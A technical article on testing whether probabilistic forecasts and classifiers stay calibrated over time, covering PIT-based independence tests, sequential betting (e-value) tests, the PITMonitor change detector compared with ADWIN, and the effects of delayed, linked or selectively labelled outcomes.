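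| Stated chance of harm | Easy periods | Hard periods |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% (+0.08) | 82% (−0.08) |
| 10% | 2% (−0.08) | 18% (+0.08) |

The average residual is zero in both kinds of period, so the residuals have no autocorrelation. More data would not help a test for autocorrelation.

If the event is "the verdict was right", the monitor's confidence is always 90%. This changes the sign of the residuals in the bottom row, so their average is +0.08 in easy periods and −0.08 in hard ones. The autocorrelation is then 0.0064/0.09 ≈ 0.07 when periods are long, and a test on one lag has an even chance of detecting the fault after about 760 items. Folding the randomised PIT also prevents the cancellation, because wrong verdicts of either kind put U near 0 or 1. But the autocorrelation of V = |2U − 1| is only 0.015, so the same test would need about 17,000 items for an even chance of detection.

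Detecting other faults requires the residuals for "harmful" instead of those for "the verdict was right". Suppose harmful items become more common for a while and the monitor doesn't adjust, so that 95% of the items it marks as 90% likely to be harmful are harmful, as are 15% of those it marks as 10% likely. In other periods, the shares are 85% and 5%. The residuals for "harmful" are then positive when harmful items are more common and negative in the other periods. The residuals for "the verdict was right" cancel within each period because the errors at the two stated probabilities have opposite signs.

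An evaluator who doesn't know which fault to expect can test both events, giving each test half the allowed false-alarm rate. The evaluator could instead test the items marked 90% and those marked 10% as separate streams. That would detect either fault, but each stream has only half the data.

### Classifiers with several classes

A classifier that sorts support tickets may give probabilities to ten categories. The PIT requires ordered outcomes, because F(Y) adds up the probabilities of all values up to Y, but ticket categories have no natural order. Resin and colleagues show that the result can depend on an arbitrary choice of order. In one of their examples with three classes, the randomised PIT is uniform, but it is no longer uniform when the labels of two classes are swapped.

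They therefore distinguish full calibration, where the PIT is uniform for every order of the classes, from partial calibration, where it is uniform for at least one order, and average calibration, where it is uniform on average over all orders. Reversing an order doesn't affect whether the PIT is uniform, so only half the orders need checking, but for ten classes that is still 1,814,400.

Even full calibration does not guarantee that a classifier's top answer is right as often as its stated probability implies. Another example in *Hierarchies of Calibration* has three classes and six equally frequent forecasts, and its randomised PIT is uniform for every order of the classes. Yet the top answer is right 80% of the time when its stated probability is 2/3, and only 20% of the time when it is 1/2. A company that relied on the PIT would not learn that answers given with 50% confidence are usually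 wrong.

Turning the output into yes-or-no events is simpler. Guo and colleagues define calibration using the event "the top answer was right", and the residuals in example A use the same event. But it doesn't show whether the probabilities for the other classes are correct. Resin and colleagues describe a classifier that always gives three classes probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% when the true probabilities are 40%, 50% and 10%. Its top answer is right 40% of the time, matching its stated confidence, even though the second class is more likely.

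Calculating residuals separately for each class would reveal that error. Testing them in order could also reveal that one category of ticket had become more common without a matching change in the forecasts. Ten classes require ten tests, so the evaluator needs to set a lower false-alarm rate for each one.

### Counts

Counts, such as the number of harmful requests in a day, have a natural order, but their CDF still has jumps. The randomised PIT works for counts and can detect a distribution of the wrong shape. *Theory and Inference for a Class of Observation-driven Models* (2012) applies it to a series of counts from trading in Ericsson shares. Models based on the negative binomial distribution, whose variance can be larger than its mean, passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that models based on the Poisson distribution, whose variance always equals its mean, failed.

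In 2009, Czado, Gneiting and Held proposed a PIT histogram that needs no random draws. Suppose a forecast gives a 40% chance of at most one request and a 70% chance of at most two, and the outcome is two. The randomised PIT would be a random point between 0.4 and 0.7. The histogram instead spreads the outcome's weight evenly over that interval, so if it has ten bins, the three between 0.4 and 0.7 each get a third of the weight. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) similarly avoids random draws when it measures how often outcomes fall below a stated quantile, by counting an outcome equal to the quantile as half.

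Like any histogram, this one can't test independence, because it doesn't depend on the order of the forecasts. Kheifets and Velasco keep each forecast's contribution separate. For each u between 0 and 1, they calculate the probability I_t(u) that a random draw for forecast t would be at or below u. If the forecasts are ideal, the product

$$I_t(u_1)\,I_{t-1}(u_2)$$

averages u₁u₂ for every pair of levels. A departure can therefore reveal dependence between neighbours, and this is the test without random draws that rejected all eight interest-rate models. For a yes-or-no outcome, I_t(u) − u is the residual times a factor that depends only on u and p. With constant p, the test is therefore essentially a one-lag test on the residuals.

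Resin and colleagues also study another check for counts, double PIT calibration, which Lu Yang introduced in 2024. It uses F(Y) without a random draw, and because these values aren't uniform even for ideal forecasts, it compares their distribution with the one the forecasts imply. Neither this check nor uniformity of the randomised PIT implies the other. One of their examples passes the double PIT check but fails every other kind of calibration they consider for ordered outcomes, and another has a uniform randomised PIT but fails the double PIT check. For yes-or-no outcomes, double PIT calibration is also equivalent to auto-calibration, so example A passes it too.

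A pooled calibration check can miss substantial errors in a model's confidence. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) presents a model that forecasts weekly syphilis cases in each prefecture. In a pooled check, the empirical CDF of the randomised probability integral transform (PIT) stayed within 0.011 of the diagonal, but the paper warns that this doesn't establish calibration at each place and time. When the model combined the prefectures as if their errors were independent, its 95% intervals for the national total contained the actual number in only 83% of weeks.

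## Testing while the stream is still running

The tests described so far apply to a finished record, and their false-alarm rates hold only if the evaluator fixed the record's length in advance. The operator of a deployed system usually wants to check after each outcome and act as soon as something looks wrong.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the evaluator runs it once. An evaluator who reruns it as the record grows and acts on the first rejection gets false alarms more often. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, measured this effect for a test that compares expected and actual numbers of events among people with similar stated risks. Running the test ten times at the 5% level raised the false-alarm rate to 21%. Ten independent tests would have raised it to 40%, but here each test reused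 the earlier data.

Drift detectors, which compare new data with a reference sample, have the same problem. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran several of them for 30 days on data that never changed.

Several raised alarms on more than one day. One of them, the population stability index, raised an alarm nearly every day when daily batches held fewer than 200 samples.

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that daily checks at the 5% level will almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year. That is right if each check uses only the latest day's data. If each check uses all the data so far, the risk grows more slowly. For a simple test on a running average, it is a little under one half after 365 checks, and it keeps rising towards certainty as the checks continue.

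One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-alarm rate evenly among the looks. With ten looks at 0.5% each, Ebrahim's false-alarm rate fell to 3.0%. But the evaluator must decide on the number of looks in advance, which isn't possible if the stream has no planned end. Even with a planned end, a daily check for a year would leave only 0.014% for each look.

### Betting against the forecasts

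Another approach treats the test as a series of bets. The evaluator starts with one unit of money and, before each outcome, chooses a function f that is never negative and has an average height of 1 between 0 and 1. Such a function is a probability density. The evaluator stakes the whole unit and, once the PIT value U is known, receives f(U). If U is uniform whatever happened before, the expected payoff is

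$$E[f(U)] = \int_0^1 f(u)\,du = 1,$$

so the bet is fair. For example, f(u) = 2u pays 1.8 if U = 0.9 and 0.4 if U = 0.2. It makes money on average if outcomes tend to fall in the upper part of their forecasts.

A payoff with an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis is called an e-value. The evaluator stakes everything again on the next forecast, and may choose a new density in the light of all earlier values. The wealth after t forecasts is the product of the payoffs:

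$$M_t = f_1(U_1)\,f_2(U_2)\cdots f_t(U_t).$$

The evaluator raises an alarm when the wealth first reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, guarantees that under the null hypothesis

$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

Suppose the evaluator stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 20. No stopping rule can make a series of fair bets profitable on average, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. If the probability of reaching 20 were above 5%, the expected final wealth would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the probability is at most 5%. This limit holds over the whole stream, even if the evaluator checks the wealth after every forecast.

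*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) builds tests of this kind for PIT values. For forecasts one step ahead, the null hypothesis is that each value is uniform given all the earlier ones, which covers both uniformity and independence. Example B therefore violates it, because its constant forecast ignores the changes between easy and hard periods. The violation makes a profitable bet possible, but the evaluator still has to find one. Forecasts several steps ahead need a modified and weaker test.

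### Choosing the bet

Arnold and colleagues' simplest method fits a density from the beta family to all the PIT values so far and bets that the next one will follow it. Beta densities can be flat, sloping, humped or U-shaped, so they cover the shapes that forecasts with a wrong centre or spread usually produce. A second method uses a smoothed histogram of the past values, which can take any shape. In both methods, the first ten payoffs are set at 1 because a fit to few values is unreliable. The evaluator also holds back 1/t of the stake at step t, because a payoff of zero would wipe out the wealth for good.

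In simulations with 360 forecasts, the beta bets detected errors in spread more often than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on U, but detected errors in the centre less often. Folding the PIT values would have made the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test more sensitive to spread too, so the comparison somewhat overstates the bets' advantage. Part of the bets' power came from stopping early. When Arnold and colleagues used only the wealth after the last forecast, the bets rejected less often than the ordinary tests.

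Betting with a density fitted to all past values works poorly against example B. Once the record covers many periods, the pooled values are uniform, so the fitted density is nearly flat and every payoff is close to 1. A monitor that starts with an empty record has a better chance. If it starts in a long easy period, the values so far are humped, and the wealth may reach 20 before the period ends. If the wealth doesn't reach 20 by then, betting on the humped density reduces it in the hard period that follows.

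Arnold and colleagues found such a reversal in real one-day-ahead forecasts of wind gusts at Schwerin, one of 22 German weather stations they studied. The forecasts were biased throughout the record, which runs from 2009 to early 2014, but the direction of the bias changed around the end of 2011. The wealth had exceeded 10 million by then and fell close to zero by the end of the record. The PIT histogram for the whole record looks close to uniform. The early evidence still counts, because under the null hypothesis the chance of the wealth ever reaching 10 million is at most one in 10 million. Chance is not a plausible explanation, even allowing for the study's 198 combinations of station, weather variable and lead time.

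To profit from example B, the bet has to change with the periods. The folded PIT, V = |2U − 1|, averages 0.352 in easy periods and 0.648 in hard ones, so a simple choice is the linear bet

$$f(V) = 1 + \lambda\left(V - \tfrac12\right), \qquad -2 \le \lambda \le 2.$$

The bet pays more than 1 when the outcome falls outside the forecast's 50% interval if λ = 1, or inside it if λ = −1. If V is uniform given the past, its mean is 1/2, so the bet is fair for any λ chosen in advance.

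Once the evaluator has recognised the period, the right sign of λ gives an expected payoff of 1 + 0.148 ≈ 1.15. In a typical run, though, wealth grows by less than 15% per step, because when payoffs are multiplied, a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. Typical growth depends on the average logarithm of the payoffs.

| Situation | Expected payoff | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|
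| Easy period, λ = −1 | 1.15 | +0.12 |
| Hard period, λ = 1 | 1.15 | +0.10 |
| Either period, wrong sign | 0.85 | about −0.2 |
| Forecaster without a fault, either sign | 1 | −0.05 |

The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so at a growth of 0.1 per forecast, the wealth takes about 30 forecasts to reach the alarm threshold. An evaluator who knew the exact distribution of V in each kind of period could choose a density with a higher average growth, about 0.17.

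In practice the evaluator has to infer the current period from earlier values. One rule is to set λ = 1 if the average of the last ten folded values is above 1/2, and λ = −1 otherwise. When all ten come from the current period, the sign is right about 97% of the time. Just after a change, most of the ten values still come from the old period, so the sign is wrong on five or six of the next ten forecasts. With periods of 50 forecasts, the gains easily outweigh these losses. The logarithm of the wealth grows by about 3.5 per period, multiplying the wealth roughly thirtyfold, and an alarm usually comes within the first two periods.

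With periods of ten forecasts, the same rule fails. By the time the average reflects the new period, the period is nearly over, and the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.6 in each period. An evaluator who doesn't know how long the periods are can split the starting unit of wealth among several rules, for example with windows of 5, 20 and 50 values. The total is still the wealth from fair bets, so Ville's inequality applies. With three equal shares, an alarm is certain once the best rule has multiplied its share by 60 instead of 20. If the logarithm of that rule's wealth grows by 0.1 per forecast, this takes about 11 more forecasts.

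### Bets on errors and intervals

The linear bet also works for yes-or-no outcomes, without the random draw that weakens the randomised PIT. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use it to monitor a deployed model's losses. If z is a loss between 0 and 1 and ε is the highest acceptable average loss, the wealth is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\varepsilon)\bigr), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

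The null hypothesis is that the expected loss, given the past, never exceeds ε. The distribution of losses may change in any way as long as that holds. Only excessive losses make the bet profitable, so the test does not detect when a system does better than required.

In example A, the constant confidence of 85% implies a loss of 1 on 15% of answers. With ε = 0.15 and λ = 1, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 1.85 and a right one by 0.85. In hard periods, when 28% of answers are wrong, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.055 per answer, so an alarm takes about 54 answers to trigger. If λ stayed at 1 in easy periods, the logarithm would fall by 0.15 per answer, undoing the gains of a hard period of the same length. An evaluator who sets λ to 0 when recent answers have mostly been right keeps the wealth for the next hard period.

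Timans and colleagues run one such series of bets for each possible decision threshold, such as the score above which a system flags an item. The false-alarm guarantee holds for each threshold separately, so it does not cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold looks best.

Valentin applied a similar bet to a simulated robot that estimates its position from noisy distance measurements. The robot's software represents its uncertainty as 500 possible positions and doesn't account for the robot's steady drift to one side. At each step, the monitor draws a random direction, forms a 90% interval for the position along that direction, and records a hit if the true position falls inside. It bets that the hit rate is below 90%. If it bets on a rate of 80%, for example, each miss doubles its wealth and each hit reduces it by 11%.

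| Size of the drift | Runs with an alarm within 500 steps | Median time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the standard drift | 0 of 20 | – |
| Standard | 3 of 20 | About step 330 |
| Twice the standard drift | 9 of 20 | About step 143 |

Larger drift led to more and earlier alarms, but even at the highest drift the monitor missed it in more than half the runs. There were no alarms at half the standard drift, which Valentin takes as a sign that false alarms are under control. But the software's model was still wrong in those runs, so they don't measure the false-alarm rate. A random direction also often points across the drift, where the error is small.

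A fixed bet on misses is a poor test of example B, whose 90% intervals contain nearly all outcomes in easy periods and 80% in hard ones. If the alternative hypothesis is 80% coverage, log wealth grows on average by 0.04 per forecast in hard periods and falls by 0.12 in easy ones.

### Inflation forecasts

In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied Arnold and colleagues' beta bets to forecasts of consumer price inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They built nine forecasting models and issued forecasts each month using only the data up to that month. The US record has 470 monthly forecasts and the euro area record has 175. The table compares the wealth from these bets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the whole record for some of the one-month-ahead forecasts.

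| Model | Region | Wealth | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic factor model | United States | About 10⁴ in the 1990s, then falling | p = 0.97 |
| Dynamic factor model | Euro area | Near 1 until late 2022, then about 10⁷ | p = 0.815 |
| Rolling mean | United States | About 10³⁴ | p near 0 |
| Distributional random forest | Euro area | 100 early on, then below 1 | p = 0.004 |

The dynamic factor model summarises about 20 economic series in a few common trends. In the euro area, its forecasts were well calibrated for about a decade and then too narrow during the inflation surge after the pandemic. The final test can miss a short run of bad forecasts at the end of a long record because it has little effect on the pooled PIT values, but the bets showed the failure while it was happening.

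The US case resembles example B, but with much longer periods. The model's forecasts were too wide in the 1990s, so the fitted density became humped and the wealth grew. In the early 2000s the forecasts became too narrow. Grob and colleagues point out that the wealth then fell even though calibration had not improved, because the humped bet lost on values near 0 and 1. Falling wealth therefore doesn't show that a system has recovered. A bet on recent folded values might have gained in both periods.

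At longer horizons, where the sequential test is weaker, the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected some forecasts for which the betting wealth hardly grew. For US forecasts that assumed no change in inflation, its p-values were between 0.001 and 0.005. These p-values are hard to interpret because forecasts several months ahead overlap, which makes their PIT values dependent.

### PITMonitor and changes in calibration

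Arnold and colleagues' bets will eventually raise an alarm about a system that has been slightly miscalibrated since its release, even if its operator knows and accepts that. Farran's PITMonitor instead tests for a change. Its null hypothesis is that the PIT values are independent draws from one distribution, which need not be uniform.

1. Compute the new PIT value, U_t, and its rank R_t among all t values so far, where the smallest has rank 1.
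2. Turn the rank into a number between 0 and 1 with the help of a random draw W between 0 and 1:

$$p_t = \frac{R_t-1+W}{t}.$$

If the new value is the second smallest of five, p_t is a random point between 0.2 and 0.4. Under the null hypothesis the newest value is equally likely to have any rank, so p_t is uniform whatever the distribution of U.

3. Bet on p_t with a histogram of the earlier values p₁, …, p_{t−1}. The histogram has B bins, and each starts with a count of 1. If the bin that contains p_t has a count of c and all the counts add up to C, the payoff is e_t = Bc/C. With 100 bins and a total count of 1,000, a value in a bin with a count of 15 pays 1.5.
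4. Divide the starting unit among bettors who begin at different times. The bettor who begins at time τ gets a share of 1/(τ(τ + 1)), and these shares add up to 1. The total wealth of those who have begun is easy to update:

$$M_t = e_t\left(M_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t(t+1)}\right), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

5. Raise an alarm when M_t reaches 1/α. Then estimate when the change happened, by finding the starting point after which the values of p are most clearly not uniform.

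Starting bettors at different times helps because nobody knows when a change will come. A single bettor who started on the first day could lose most of their money on random fluctuations before there was any change to detect, while one who starts just after the change has no earlier losses to recover.

PITMonitor does not detect overconfidence that has been constant from the start. It may raise an alarm when calibration improves, because an improvement also changes the distribution of U. Farran suggests looking at the PIT histogram after an alarm to see whether calibration improved or worsened. An operator who also needs to know whether the forecasts were calibrated to begin with needs another test.

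The null hypothesis also requires independence. Forecasts whose errors vary slowly can violate this requirement without any lasting change, and the guarantee against false alarms then no longer applies. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) reports that related detectors, which also bet on ranks, raise false alarms for this reason when they monitor models that keep adapting to new data.

Example B breaks the null hypothesis too, but PITMonitor would probably not raise an alarm. After many periods, the pooled ranks are roughly uniform, so the histogram is nearly flat. Farran warns that changes that quickly reverse may go undetected. A period of 50 forecasts is too short to fill a histogram of 100 bins.

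### PITMonitor against ADWIN

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams of numbers. In each stream, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed after 2,500 outcomes, and another 2,500 followed. A neural network trained on 10,000 examples predicted a normal distribution for each new outcome. Farran compared PITMonitor with seven standard drift detectors at their default settings. The strongest of these was ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent values and discards the older part when its average differs too much from that of the newer part. ADWIN was applied to the forecast errors and did not use the stated uncertainty. The table gives the average number of outcomes between the change and the alarm.

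| Change | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, for all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, for all inputs | 189 | 27 |
| Sudden, for some inputs, spreading in three stages | 1,919 | 115 |

PITMonitor raised a false alarm before the change in 3.8% of the streams and ADWIN in 0.9%. Farran reports detection rates of 96.2% and 99.1%, which account for all the remaining streams. So each method detected the change in every stream where it hadn't already raised a false alarm. The methods differ only in their delays and false alarms, and ADWIN had shorter delays and fewer false alarms on this benchmark.

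ADWIN's delay of 27 for both sudden and gradual changes is probably due to the timing of its checks. By default, the software checks for a change only at every 32nd value, and the first check after the change comes at value 2,528. In the third scenario, the stages begin about 830 outcomes apart, so PITMonitor's average delay of 1,919 means it typically raised an alarm only in the last stage, when the change affected the most inputs.

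The benchmark doesn't test the main advantage that Farran claims for PITMonitor. Every change in the benchmark affected the accuracy of the forecasts, so a detector that looks only at errors could find it. A system can also become overconfident while its errors stay the same size, for example if an update makes it issue narrower distributions. PIT values would reveal that, but the errors would not.

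Unlike ADWIN, PITMonitor guarantees that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the stream runs. ADWIN limits the chance of a false alarm for each window, but not across all the windows in an open-ended stream. Its 0.9% chance of a false alarm is for 2,500 forecasts. If false alarms continued at that rate, the chance of at least one would reach 5% after about 14,000 forecasts and 50% after about 190,000.

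Whether that matters depends on the stream. A system that issues one forecast a day needs 38 years to reach 14,000, while a busy classifier may need an hour. An operator who can easily investigate a false alarm may accept one every few hundred thousand forecasts in return for faster detection. The guarantee matters more if an alarm shuts the system down, or if the operator has to state the false-alarm rate to a regulator. If the stream has a known end, ADWIN can also have a guarantee. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) sets ADWIN's threshold from the planned length T, and proves that the chance of any false cut in the whole stream is then at most 2/T.

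### Changes after a long stable period

PITMonitor's lifetime guarantee makes late changes harder to detect. The bettor who begins at forecast 2,501 gets a share of only about one part in 6.3 million. To bring the total to 20 alone, that bettor must multiply the share by about 125 million. The logarithm of the required growth is 18.6, compared with 3.0 for someone who starts with the whole unit. At the growth of 0.1 per step in example B, that would take about 190 steps instead of 30. (Other bettors who begin at about the same time contribute too, so the real difference is somewhat smaller.)

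The histogram adds to the delay. After a long stable period it contains many values from before the change, and new ones alter its shape only slowly. Farran derives the expected payoff after m values before the change and n after it. If the histogram was flat at the time of the change, and the new values of p keep a fixed distribution, the expected payoff is

$$E[e_t] = 1 + \frac{n}{B+m+n}\,B\delta.$$

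Here δ measures how far the new distribution is from uniform. Suppose the new values of p are spread evenly over half of the 100 bins and never fall in the other half, which makes Bδ = 1. The expected payoff after 50 new values depends strongly on how long the stable period lasted.

| Values before the change | Expected payoff after 50 new values |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.125 |
| 2,500 | 1.019 |
| 25,000 | 1.002 |

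The signal also fades with time because each new PIT value is ranked among all earlier ones. As values from after the change accumulate, new ones look less unusual. Farran warns that the wealth may grow too slowly to reach the threshold before the signal disappears, and suggests using fewer bins or periodically resetting the histogram. All the simulated changes came after 2,500 forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show how much longer the delays would be if the change came after 25,000.

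Another solution is to give every new bettor a full unit instead of an ever smaller share. Late changes are then as easy to detect as early ones, provided the bets adapt quickly. The guarantee is weaker, because the total stake grows without limit and a false alarm will come eventually, but the average time until it comes has a lower bound. After t steps, the bettors have put in t units. Since the bets are fair, the expected total wealth when the evaluator stops equals the expected number of steps. If the alarm comes when the total wealth reaches 20, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 20 steps, and with a threshold of 10,000 it is at least 10,000 steps.

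*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which monitors models of credit risk, gives a guarantee of this kind for monthly data, with a mean time of at least 20 months before a false alarm. That may be enough for a bank that reviews its models every year or two. A monitor that issues thousands of forecasts a day would need a far higher threshold. Raising the threshold adds little delay, because the wealth grows exponentially once a bet starts winning. At a growth rate of 0.1 per forecast, raising it from 20 to 1 million delays the alarm by about 108 forecasts.

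## Late, missing and linked outcomes

A system with no fault can fail an independence test. The theorem of Diebold and colleagues assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before issuing the next forecast. In many deployments, outcomes arrive late, in linked groups, or not at all.

### Forecasts that overlap

Suppose a system forecasts electricity demand every day for the day one week ahead. A cold spell that begins the day after tomorrow will push demand above the forecasts made today and tomorrow, and neither could have allowed for it. The two errors are therefore related even if both forecasts are ideal.

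A simple model in which each day's demand equals the previous day's plus an independent normal shock shows how strong the relation can be. The error of an ideal forecast h days ahead is the sum of the h shocks that follow it. Two forecasts issued k days apart share h − k of these shocks when k is below h, so their errors have a correlation of 1 − k/h. Otherwise the correlation is zero. For normal errors with correlation ρ, the correlation of the PIT values is (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2). Forecasts seven days ahead give the following values.

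| Lag in days | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the errors | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Autocorrelation of U | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0 |

With 200 forecasts, the usual bound is 0.14, so a test at lag 1 would almost certainly reject these ideal forecasts. Tsyplakov (2011) points out in *Evaluating Density Forecasts: A Comment* that PIT values from forecasts several steps ahead are generally dependent. Arnold and colleagues therefore call forecasts calibrated at lag h if each PIT value is uniform given all the values at least h steps earlier. Under this definition, dependence is evidence of a fault only at lag h or beyond.

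The simplest remedy is to test only every h-th value, which discards most of the data. Suppose the forecasts in example B are for seven steps ahead, and the easy and hard periods last 50 steps each. The autocorrelation of the folded PIT at lag 7 is about 0.19, so a test on one lag needs about 107 values, and therefore about 750 forecasts, for an even chance of detecting the fault. If outcomes arrived immediately, a test at lag 1 would need about 60 forecasts.

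An evaluator who only wants to test uniformity can keep all the values and allow for their dependence when setting the critical value. *Evaluating the Calibration of Multi-Step-Ahead Density Forecasts Using Raw Moments* (2011) develops tests that compare the averages of the PIT values, their squares and higher powers with the averages a uniform distribution implies, and Example B would still pass these tests.

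### Betting on late outcomes

Arnold and colleagues monitor forecasts with e-values, which are the payoffs of fair bets. They split a stream of forecasts made h steps ahead into h series. For daily forecasts made seven days ahead, there is one series for each day of the week. The evaluator bets on each series separately and averages the wealth across the seven.

This average is a valid e-value at a date fixed in advance. But raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 no longer limits the false-alarm rate to 5% over the whole stream. The evaluator placed the bet on Monday's outcome a week earlier, and by Sunday knows six of the seven shocks that will decide it. If those shocks show that the bet will probably lose, the evaluator could stop on Sunday, while the wealth is still high.

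Arnold and colleagues' solution is to average the highest wealth that each series has reached so far and to raise the threshold from 1/α to

$$\frac{e\,\ln h}{\alpha},$$

where e ≈ 2.718. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 38 for forecasts two steps ahead, 106 for seven and 135 for twelve. If the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.1 per bet in every series, reaching 106 takes about 47 bets, compared with 30 for a threshold of 20. The split costs more than the higher threshold does. Each series has only one bet a week, so 47 bets take about 330 days.

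Another option is to count every open bet at its lowest possible payoff. The linear bet on the folded PIT, 1 + λ(V − ½), has a payoff of at least 0.5 when λ is 1 or −1. The open bets can therefore at most halve the average wealth, and a threshold of 40 is enough for any h. Arnold and colleagues warn that this correction can be very conservative for other bets. For example, a fitted beta density can come close to zero, and the correction would then remove nearly all the wealth.

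The inflation forecasts that Grob and colleagues tested show the loss of power. Their euro area record has at most 175 monthly forecasts, so at a horizon of twelve months each of the twelve series has fewer than 15 values. The wealth from bets against the rolling-mean forecast rose sharply at a horizon of one month but stayed flat at twelve. A severe fault can still be detected at the longer horizon, as when the wealth from bets against one model's twelve-month forecasts for the United States reached about 10³⁶ during the financial crisis of 2008–2009.

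In these formulas, h is a number of forecasts, so it can be very large even when the delay is short. If a classifier handles 500 tickets a day and staff check its answers two days later, h is about 1,000, and testing only every thousandth answer would leave too few to be useful. The evaluator can instead average the residuals for each day and test the daily averages at lags of three days or more. In example A, the daily average would be close to +0.13 in easy periods and −0.13 in hard ones, and chance variation would have a standard deviation of 0.02 or less.

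### Outcomes that share a cause

Forecast errors can also be correlated because the outcomes depend on the same event, as when a system answers ten questions about one election before the result comes in. Suppose it answers 200 yes-or-no questions in 20 such groups of 10. It correctly gives each event a probability of 85%, and any two residuals in the same group have a correlation of 0.3.

The sum of m residuals in a group has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ times the variance. With n questions in all, the variance of the share of events that happen is therefore

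$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The bracket is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 questions carry as much information as 200/3.7 ≈ 54 independent ones for estimating the pooled frequency. The standard deviation of the frequency rises from 2.5 to 4.9 percentage points. A calibration test that ignores the links and has a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would reject this correct system about 31% of the time.

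The figure of 54 doesn't apply to every comparison. If each group contains five easy and five hard questions, the group's shared surprise largely cancels when the evaluator compares easy questions with hard ones. If all the residuals also have the same variance, the 200 questions make this comparison as precise as 200/0.7 ≈ 286 independent questions would.

The links also affect independence tests. If each group's questions are adjacent in the record, 180 of the 199 neighbouring pairs come from the same group, and the autocorrelation at lag 1 is about 0.27, nearly twice the usual bound. Even ideal forecasts can have this autocorrelation if the system answers all ten questions in a group before any outcome arrives. If the outcomes arrive one at a time, the autocorrelation shows that the system didn't learn from the first few when it could have.

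A safe test uses one value per group, such as the average residual, but with only 20 groups it has little power. If the system forecasts all the outcomes in a group jointly, the evaluator can also test whether it correctly forecasts how they are linked. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) evaluates weather forecasts made up of many scenarios for a region. It reduces each scenario to one number, such as the average wind speed, and finds the rank of the actual average among the scenario averages. If the forecasts understate how strongly places vary together, the actual average will too often be higher or lower than nearly all the scenario averages.

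### Models that never see outcomes

Many classifiers and monitors are frozen, meaning that nobody updates them after release and they receive no outcomes. Every outcome therefore comes too late for a frozen model to use, no matter how soon the operator learns it.

Even Strähl and Ziegel's extended version of the independence theorem assumes that every forecaster has access to past outcomes. Under Tsyplakov's more general definition, a forecast is ideal for an information set if it is the true distribution of the outcome given that information. If the information set contains only the current input, ideal forecasts can still have dependent PIT values.

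Suppose accuracy in example A falls from 98% to 72% whenever a supplier changes a product without announcing it, and nothing in the tickets reveals the change. Half the tickets arrive in such periods, so 85% is the correct probability given only the text of a ticket. The residuals still have an autocorrelation of 0.13, and a long enough record will fail the independence test.

The failure establishes that 85% is the wrong probability to rely on in the current period. Users need to know that whatever the cause. It does not establish that the model ignored information it had. The difference can be stated with a condition that Tsyplakov gives for ideal forecasts, here written for a yes-or-no outcome:

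$$E\bigl[(Y-p)\,g(\Omega)\bigr]=0 \quad\text{for every function } g.$$

Here Ω is the information set, so the residual must be uncorrelated with anything the forecaster could have calculated from it. An independence test uses earlier residuals as g. If the current residual is correlated with them, someone who knows the earlier outcomes could improve the forecast. To show that a frozen model failed to use information it had, the evaluator needs a g that depends only on the model's inputs, such as the product mentioned in a ticket.

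The two findings need different repairs. Retraining A on the same kind of tickets would not help if the text doesn't reveal the supplier's changes. But the operator could add a layer that raises or lowers the stated confidence according to how many recent answers were right. The combined system receives outcomes, so it is fair to test its final output for independence, as long as the test allows for any delay in the labels.

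### When only some outcomes have labels

An evaluator can calculate PIT values only for forecasts with recorded outcomes. If staff choose which items to check, those outcomes can be a misleading sample.

Suppose a monitor gives each of 1,000 commands a 10% chance of being harmful, and exactly 100 are. Staff review only the commands that a second tool flags.

| Commands | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
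|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Reviewed | 60 | 90 | 40% |

The monitor is calibrated on average, but it looks underconfident by 30 points when only the reviewed commands are counted. 10% of its randomised PIT values should exceed 0.9, but 40% do in the reviewed sample. Changes in reviewing practice can also create a false pattern over time. If staff check flagged commands in some months and a random sample in others, the average residual is +0.3 in the flagged months and 0 in the random ones. An independence test would then reject the monitor even though difficulty never changed.

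If staff use the monitor's own probability to choose which items to review, the reviewed items can't show whether its low probabilities are accurate. Suppose the monitor gives 100 commands a 60% chance of being harmful and the other 900 a 2% chance, and staff review only those above 50%. If 60 of the 100 turn out to be harmful, the monitor looks perfectly calibrated. The reviewed results would be the same even if 90 of the 900 unreviewed commands were harmful, instead of the 18 that the 2% probability implies.

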